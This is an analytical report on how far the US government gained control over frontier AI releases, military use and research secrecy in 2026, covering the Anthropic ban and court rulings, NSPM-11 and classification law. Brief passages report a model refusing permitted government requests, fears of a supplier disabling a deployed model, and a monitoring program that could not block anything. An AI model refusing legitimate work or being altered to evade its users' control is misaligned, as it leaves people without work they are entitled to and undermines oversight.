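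Others suspected that the June order came from a grudge against Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that senior officials had attacked the company in public. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising its product as a kind of weapon.

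The administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit its next release in the same month as the order to Anthropic, which suggests that punishing Anthropic was not the whole aim. OpenAI received a request rather than an order. That difference fits favouritism, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not. The evidence favours a real security concern, perhaps combined with less patience for a company the administration disliked.

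The sequence of events matters more than the motive for judging who held the decision. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. If that is right, Fable was pulled despite the company's refusal, which means the government had control over the release and not just influence.

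### Power, limits or both

The episode is easy to read as an exercise of state power. One letter took two leading products off the market within hours, with no hearing and no published evidence, and the company obeyed an order it thought wrong. It got the models back on the market by changing them and making commitments about models it had not yet built.

Yet the government backed down in under three weeks, accepting a fix that left the underlying model as capable as before. Keeping the ban would have meant defending a doubtful legal theory in court and holding an American company's best product off the market, even though the administration wants the country to lead in AI. The government would face the same problems with each new ban, so this power is better suited to winning concessions than to deciding each release.

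Each reading is right about a different period. From 12 to 30 June, the state had the final say over whether these two models stayed available. Since then Anthropic has had it again, on conditions that the department can revisit. The veto is therefore no longer a current transfer of power, but the reserved right to reimpose it is a sign that another transfer could follow.

That assessment could still change. A court ruling that remote use is not an export would remove most of the threat. Commerce could instead publish a general control on models above some technical level, which Mayer Brown thinks is possible. That would replace a letter to one company with a standing licence requirement for the whole industry, a far stronger sign that power is moving to the state than anything that happened in June.

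### Two delays at OpenAI

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of vetted partners instead of the public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Altman accepted extensive safety testing but, in a post quoted in teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*, objected to "the government picking the customers".

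It is unclear how far the government chose the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told officials about the partners' participation. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, officials had to approve access case by case. If they could reject a partner, they held part of the release decision.

The request followed no established procedure. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said that day that the executive order's voluntary framework did not exist yet. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which makes its consent hard to interpret. But Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, so fear of a similar letter cannot fully explain its consent.

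OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, in August, and from outside the delay looked much the same. The company acted under its own safety policy, first published in 2023, after internal tests could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is evidence only that OpenAI notified the government. A delay counts as a sign of state power only if there is also evidence that the state wanted it.

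### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not show it to the public. Representatives of more than a dozen companies went through the document at the White House the next day. The executive order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the White House would not publish something merely because it was unclassified.

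Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the government would be limiting a company's internal use of its own model, which goes beyond controlling its release.

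The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer could therefore avoid review by publishing a model's weights, even though this is the only kind of release that can't be reversed.

Several critics say the arrangement is a licensing system in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in 高's article that the programme is voluntary in name, but that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, the company has no room to refuse.

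A licensing system needs a class of products that require permission, an examiner, a waiting period and a penalty for releasing a product without permission. The framework has something like the first three, and the June letter showed companies what the penalty might be. But as far as outsiders know, developers don't need permission to release a model. The order doesn't require government approval when the 30 days end, and a developer may release a model on day 31 or never submit it. The system is closer to expected testing than to licensing, although the government could use a different law to block a release.

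To settle the question, outsiders would need to see what happens when a leading developer releases a covered model without submitting it for review. Secrecy largely prevents this, because outsiders don't know which models are covered and so can't tell whether a company declined review or never needed it.

Secrecy also affects competition. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown it to selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, who must now plan around rules that their largest competitors have read.

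The advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participants and the legal authority, and sued on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages disclosed little except that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models it covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments.

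### When developers ask for control

In its protest against the June order, Anthropic conceded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The power to block training would give the state a veto over whether a model is built at all, which the June order did not address.

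David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase means that an industry or its largest firms shape regulation to benefit themselves, for example through requirements only rich companies can afford. Sacks had accused Anthropic of this before the June order.

The charge has some force, because audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and the secret framework has already shown how a few firms can get access that the rest lack. But a veto on risky training and a wait between generations would first restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would more likely ask for a requirement to hold an expensive licence that it already had. A company can also be motivated by both self-interest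 and safety, since a rule may help the firm that proposed it and still reduce a real danger.

A transfer of power to the state is still a transfer if the developer asked for it. A company that changes its mind can leave a voluntary programme but remains bound by a statute. If Congress passed Amodei's law and officials then blocked an Anthropic training run that the company thought safe, its earlier support for the law would not exempt it. Consent does change what the state can do afterwards, because a law can set criteria, deadlines and appeals, none of which Anthropic could see in the June letter. A statute might therefore give the government a firmer right to block models but less freedom in how it used that right.

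A developer's request is weak evidence of a shift in power until legislators act on it, and in autumn 2026 they showed little sign of doing so. In late September, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment had no means of enforcement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed federal legislation and praised the industry's "self-policing". His administration had withdrawn two models by letter in June, but it did not want a law giving it the power to do so.

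Other companies have taken different positions. OpenAI wants a single federal standard to replace state laws, while Google prefers voluntary audits checked by an independent body under federal oversight. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have campaigned against early restrictions on models themselves. A law of the kind Amodei wants would be a transfer of power that these three companies had opposed.

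## Military authority over how a deployed model is used

Whoever controls a model's release does not necessarily decide what buyers may do with it afterwards. To judge who does, an observer has to distinguish four relationships between the armed forces and a supplier, several of which can exist at once.

### Customer, operator, setter of terms and commander

A military that buys a model as a customer accepts the supplier's usage policy, the rules on what users may do. A military can also operate the model on networks it controls, where the supplier can't watch or interrupt its use. If it sets the terms, it decides which uses the contract allows. If it commands the supplier, it can stop the company from changing or withdrawing the model.

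| Relation | Clause or order that would show it | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | A clause that makes the supplier's usage policy part of the contract | The supplier, over permitted uses |
| Operator | Approval to run the model on a military network, with no remote access for the supplier | The supplier on paper, the military in practice |
| Setter of terms | A clause that allows "any lawful use" | The military, within the law |
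| Commander | A clause or order forbidding the supplier to disable, alter or withdraw the model without official consent | The military, over changes and withdrawal |

A military gains the right to decide how a model is used through the "any lawful use" clause, not through the purchase itself. The ban on interference also gives it at least some say over whether the model is changed or withdrawn. A military can have either right without the other. For instance, if it rents the model on the supplier's servers, it may decide how to use the model while the supplier can still change or withdraw it.

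At the start of 2026, the Pentagon was both a customer and an operator of Claude, Anthropic's model. Judge Rita Lin described the arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

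The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov included a monitoring program that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the program couldn't block anything.

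In practice, the Pentagon could already use Claude for anything Anthropic had not trained it to refuse. The later dispute was about a limit the Pentagon had agreed to by contract, but Anthropic would probably never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

### Two refused uses and an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

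On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order was the best early sign in the affair because it was public, written and applied to all suppliers, and it came 46 days before the ultimatum to Anthropic.

Hegseth delivered that ultimatum in person on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defence systems and contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

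Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business.

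The two posts also came closer to military command over a supplier than anything else in the dispute. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time. Nobody learned whether the government could have enforced such an order, because Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

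### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

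As Anthropic explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon had relied on both section 3252, a procurement power that Congress created in 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case with Judge Lin in California and another with the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Lin suspended the actions before her on 26 March. But on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

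On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first. She held that Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, applies to covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

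Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. In mid-March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and instead cited the risk of a tampered update. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

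Her ruling did not affect the designation under the 2018 law. Michael wrote in early September that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, a day after Lutnick, the commerce secretary, commented on the company. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took the exchange as evidence that the administration was not entirely aligned.

The appeals court upheld the remaining designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Karen Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in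 May, dissented.

Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The appeals ruling does not support the wider measures that Lin struck down, including the ban on all business between contractors and Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

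The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These reversals are weak evidence for the prediction without a count of the petitions the court turned down, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

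### Who may limit a lawful use

The government's main argument is that it is undemocratic for a company to forbid legal uses of its model, because no voter approved that rule. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is legal. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

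A second argument concerns reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief on the government's side, and Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the president's agenda. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. The appeals majority had a similar worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

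Anthropic replied that a model's developer knows best where it fails. The company had set its limits in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon cited one incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but it did not identify any step the company took to stop that use, and Amodei had since confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

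The government's best point is that an officer under fire can't wait for an executive to approve an exception by phone. That is a reason to settle the limits beforehand or buy from someone else, but it doesn't make the supplier a potential saboteur.

Anthropic also has a stronger case for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. The weapons limit resembles a helicopter maker's stated maximum load, since it rests on what the product can safely do and could disappear as the product improves. The surveillance limit rests partly on a judgment about what a government should do to its citizens, and a more accurate model would make surveillance more worrying. The government has a better argument there that elected officials should decide, although requiring use to be "lawful" protects citizens less where the law is out of date and the department's own lawyers are the first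 to interpret it.

Under either argument, a company may refuse to sell and a government may refuse to buy. The dispute is over what consequences a company may face for refusing. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in its vendor could be enough to justify exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so by that reasoning only trust would separate an approved supplier from an excluded one. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

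The two courts also seem to disagree about a technical fact. The appeals majority worried about models that shut down, while Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed Claude. Both positions make sense if the danger is a refusal the developer trained into the model, which would need no remote access. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

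Even under an "any lawful use" clause, a model can refuse a task that the contract allows, so the military might not get everything it wants. A demand for a say in what the developer trains the model to refuse would be a further sign that power is moving to the state. The state would then be deciding how the company builds the model as well as how it is used.

### What Memorandum 11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, turned several of the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic into general policy. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject.

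Section 2(c) is the most important provision for control. It writes the fourth relation, command over changes and withdrawal, into policy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

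The word "capability" makes the provision stricter than a ban on interference, because a supplier that promises never to switch off a rented model could still do so. The most secure way for an agency to comply would be to hold the weights on its own machines, as the Pentagon in effect already did with Claude. A contract might be enough for a model on a company's servers, since the memorandum allows contractual clauses.

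Section 2(c) does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", so a company could in theory give up all power to disable its model while keeping a contractual ban on autonomous weapons. Officials might argue that such a ban would also "prevent use", and the text is unclear on this point. Hegseth's January order is clearer evidence that the military intends to set the terms.

Section 3(b) requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One refusal would not obviously amount to a repeated pattern. The requirement also covers subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year where they need the company for national security, and must report each one to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. These exceptions let an agency exclude a supplier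 in principle while continuing to use its best model.

Section 4(a) of the memorandum requires agencies to update their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. This provision may give the government more control over use than the threat of termination does, because it makes each supplier easier to replace. But buying from several vendors is also ordinary good purchasing, which a government would do even if it had no wish to control AI companies.

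Section 3(a) orders an update and annual review of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The update matters to the Anthropic dispute because under an "any lawful use" clause a supplier's only protection is the government's own rules, and the government can rewrite this directive without asking the supplier or Congress.

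Section 2(d) of the memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. Anthropic's limit would also have covered legal mass surveillance. The privacy group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

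Under section 3(d), a classified annex will cover "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders can't rule out that the annex adds conditions for suppliers or exceptions to the public text, but they can watch for its effects in contracts. Crowell & Moring expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Those requirements would matter more to a company than the memorandum itself, because the memorandum creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

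An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memorandum as an attempt to redefine relations between the US government and frontier AI companies, as well as to speed up military use of AI. Section 2(c) and the termination rule support that interpretation, but most of the rest of the memorandum concerns hiring, training, testing and security.

### What fell due in September and October

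The memorandum gave agencies 90 days, until 3 September, for some tasks and 120 days, until 3 October, for others. Outsiders could confirm some of the main items more easily than others.

| Due | Item | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Updated directive on autonomous weapons | The new text, or a contract or order that cites it |
| 3 September | Policy on governing AI in national security systems | The policy, or agency rules that cite it |
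| 3 September | Classified annex | An official acknowledgement that it exists |
| 3 September | Plan for access to advanced computing | The plan, or budget requests based on it |
| 3 October | Purchasing rules for several vendors | New rules, or tenders open to several model suppliers |
| 3 October | Security partnerships with AI companies | Announcements by the agencies or companies |

A deadline in a presidential memorandum is evidence that officials were told to do something, but not that they did it. Each item should therefore count as ordered, and as delivered only when something in the right-hand column appears. Because the annex is classified, a lack of public evidence is almost no indication of whether it was delivered.

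The directive deserves the closest attention. If a new version loosened the requirement for human judgment, the military could use the models of every supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" for more purposes. The contracts would not change, so an observer who followed only contracts would miss this.

### A company that refuses and loses the customer

Anthropic still owns Claude's weights, trains new versions and writes the rules for its other customers. The Pentagon did not gain the right to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes, so the attempt to transfer the decision on use failed. If the Pentagon removes Claude from its systems, neither side will have any military use of the model left to decide.

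The refusal was still expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen, but Lin attributed the rise to her order suspending the measures. The September ruling covers only the Pentagon's supply chain, but lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

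If the Pentagon had only wanted a different supplier, it could have just ended the contract. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, noted that the department used a rarely invoked law instead of ordinary procurement channels. The heavier penalty also affects companies outside the dispute, because it shows them what could happen if they refuse.

The evidence of a transfer is therefore mostly in the contracts of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced its "all lawful purposes" agreement, which includes technical limits, within hours of the break. An observer can count how many frontier developers have accepted such a clause and check whether any of them still has a limit it can enforce. If every leading supplier has accepted the clause and none can enforce a limit, the military decides how frontier models are used in war, whatever happens to Anthropic.

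Anthropic's future terms with the Pentagon would also be informative. If it returned without its two limits, the exclusion would have worked as coercion, whereas if it kept them, the Pentagon would have put its need for the model above the principle.

### Company engineers inside an intelligence agency

Suppose a dozen engineers from Larch, the invented developer, start working inside an intelligence agency, where they carry agency passes and adapt Larch's model on the agency's sealed network. To an outsider this may look like the state absorbing the company. It could equally be the technical support that makers of aircraft and databases give their customers, or a way for Larch to make itself indispensable.

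The engineers' location doesn't show who controls the model. If Larch can withdraw them and the model then stops working properly, Larch has considerable influence over the agency. If the agency can retrain its copy without them and deploy the new version without Larch's consent, the agency controls both the use of that copy and any changes to it. Employment terms also matter, because an engineer who takes instructions from an agency officer and may not tell Larch what the work involves is effectively working for the state, even if Larch pays the salary.

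In April 2026, news reports cited in Judge Lin's order indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for cyber defence. The agency is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before, and the appeals court had just refused to suspend one of the two designations. Anthropic was also in frequent contact with several agencies about how best to use the model. This suggests that the government needed Mythos badly enough to use it despite the dispute, which gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could decide what the agency did with the model.

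In the Pentagon's deployment, Anthropic only supplied the model and responded to feedback and requests. Cloud companies and the department tested each new version before approving it. Anthropic engineers could have worked in the building throughout without changing who approved each version. A report that company staff are working inside an agency is therefore weak evidence of a transfer of power unless the observer also knows who directs their work, who can remove them and who approves their changes.

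## Classification of AI research

An intelligence agency can forbid an engineer working on its sealed network from telling anyone, even their own employer, what the work involves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, information is classified under American law if officials have marked it, under a statute or executive order, as needing a specific degree of protection for national security.

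Companies also choose to keep secrets, which can look like classification from outside because nothing is published in either case. A trade secret is information that a company hides from competitors but is free to publish. In a restricted release, the company chooses who may use a model. *Too dangerous to release* describes how Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos to about 50 trusted organizations. Export controls restrict access by location or nationality. The June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic could still argue in public about what the models could do. Someone who holds classified information may share it only with people the government has approved, whatever their nationality.

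### What American law allows

Most classified information in the United States falls under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued. Officials can classify information under the order only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of the order's categories, and the official must expect its disclosure to damage national security. An earlier order, since replaced, defined "control" as the originating agency's power to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, the government doesn't control a discovery made inside a company just because an agency could regulate the company.

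Suppose Larch, the invented developer, is American and uses its own money to discover a method that halves the compute needed to train a model. Officials can't classify the method under this order, however dangerous they think it is. If Larch's researchers had found the same method under an army research contract, they would have produced it for the government, and the army could classify it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can restrict purely private work, but only once the inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that publication would be "detrimental to national security", the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Some orders only restrict exports, while others require the application to be handled like any other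 classified document. An order lasts a year, and agencies can have it renewed repeatedly. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* gives the maximum penalty for wilful disclosure as a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

Inventors get little warning. Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the list of subjects that trigger a review is classified, and that the most recent readable version, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can claim compensation, but Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real". To prove a loss, an inventor usually needs evidence of interest from customers or investors, but the secrecy order prevents the inventor from approaching them.

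An AI developer can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. It may have decided not to apply anyway, since a patent application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to copy it. Nestor also argues that a 2013 reform made secrecy orders less effective by giving inventors more freedom to publish before filing.

The Atomic Energy Act has the broadest scope. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material, or using that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, even if a student works it out alone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) allows only the energy secretary or deputy secretary to classify privately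 generated information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the notice doesn't have to give any details.

A method for training AI models isn't nuclear data, and the same regulations presume mathematics and other basic science to be unclassified. But Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that some or all of a model's published weights might be Restricted Data if the public could extract nuclear weapons information from them. If the developer kept the model closed and filtered its answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers would be Restricted Data. This theory would let officials stop the release of certain weights without a contract or a new law, but it would not help them suppress a cheaper way to train models.

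None of the three laws therefore covers a training method that a developer pays for itself and doesn't try to patent. The government could classify such a method only with the company's agreement, most likely in a contract, or under a new statute, which would face a constitutional challenge. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Nestor thinks secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional for similar reasons. Courts have hardly considered the question, because few of these inventors sue.

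### From classified use to classified methods

A news report that an AI company does "classified work" could refer to any of five arrangements.

| Grade | What is secret | What the developer may still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Classified use of a commercial model | What officials ask the model, and why | Everything it knows about the model |
| Classified version | How the government's copy differs | Everything about the model it started from |
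| Classified evaluations | The government's tests and their results | The model and the developer's own test results |
| Classified research programme | Methods and findings from the programme | Research it does outside the programme |
| Classified weights or training methods | How the developer's main models work | Only what officials approve |

OpenAI's o3 is an example of classified use. In May 2025 OpenAI delivered the model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, to run on a classified supercomputer. At the time, OpenAI was also selling public access to o3 and remained free to describe it. The classified benchmark for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 belongs to the third grade.

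In the first three grades, the classified information comes from the government. Larch never had the right to reveal what the army asked its model or how the army tested it, so it loses nothing when the army classifies those facts. A classified research programme is different because Larch's own researchers produce the findings, and an official decides whether they may publish them. Larch has agreed to this, but the right to disclose anything inside the programme has still moved to the government. In the last grade, the government takes over that right for the company's main product, including work that no government paid for.

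Classified evaluations can still make a developer say less about its own work. Suppose Larch's safety team finds a weakness in a model, and an agency then shows the team a classified report on the same weakness. The regulations on Restricted Data forbid people with access to it from confirming, expanding on or commenting on the accuracy of classified information that appears in public. If a similar rule applied to AI tests, Larch's best-informed employees might have to keep quiet about a flaw that outsiders were openly discussing. Larch would still have the formal right to publish its own findings, but its lawyers might advise against doing so.

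Public evidence exists for the first three grades in the United States. There is no public evidence that officials have classified a leading developer's main weights or training methods, but a classified research programme could well exist without outsiders knowing.

### What outsiders could count

Secrecy orders have the best statistics. The figures up to 2024 come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office data.

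| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | In effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 6,543 |

The 2025 figures have weaker sources. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that includes some figures from after its date, lists 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals. Adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the withdrawals gives 6,543 orders, the same total as in *Your patent sucks*, a video that also reports the figure of 18 for private inventors.

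New secrecy orders jumped to 356 in 2024, but the Navy and Air Force asked for 281 of them, and none was imposed on a private inventor. Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so a rise may only mean that military laboratories filed more patents, not that the government is tightening control over new technology. In 2025, there were fewer new orders than the 121 in 2016. The statistics also don't separate AI from submarines or explosives, so the total is nearly useless as a sign about AI. A run of orders on private inventors at the request of the NSA would be more informative. The agency asked for two orders in 2024 and none in the four years before.

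A notice in the Federal Register that the energy secretary had classified privately generated information would be stronger evidence, because it would record the state taking away a private party's right to disclose that information. But the notice might concern ordinary nuclear engineering rather than AI, and outsiders might be unable to tell because it would not have to give details.

#### Publication rates

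If a state began to suppress a line of research, fewer papers on it should appear. There seems to be no regular public count of what frontier developers publish on each topic, but an outsider could make one. They could count the papers that each developer's staff published every quarter on, for example, training methods, hacking and medical uses, along with university papers on the same topics. A fall across all of a company's topics would suggest commercial caution. Such caution would be less likely to explain a sudden fall in one militarily useful topic at several companies in the same quarter.

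Competition between companies, rather than state control, is a strong explanation for secrecy about AI research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best models internal, since a model that speeds up research would help competitors too if it were released. Companies might hide the methods behind those models for the same reason.

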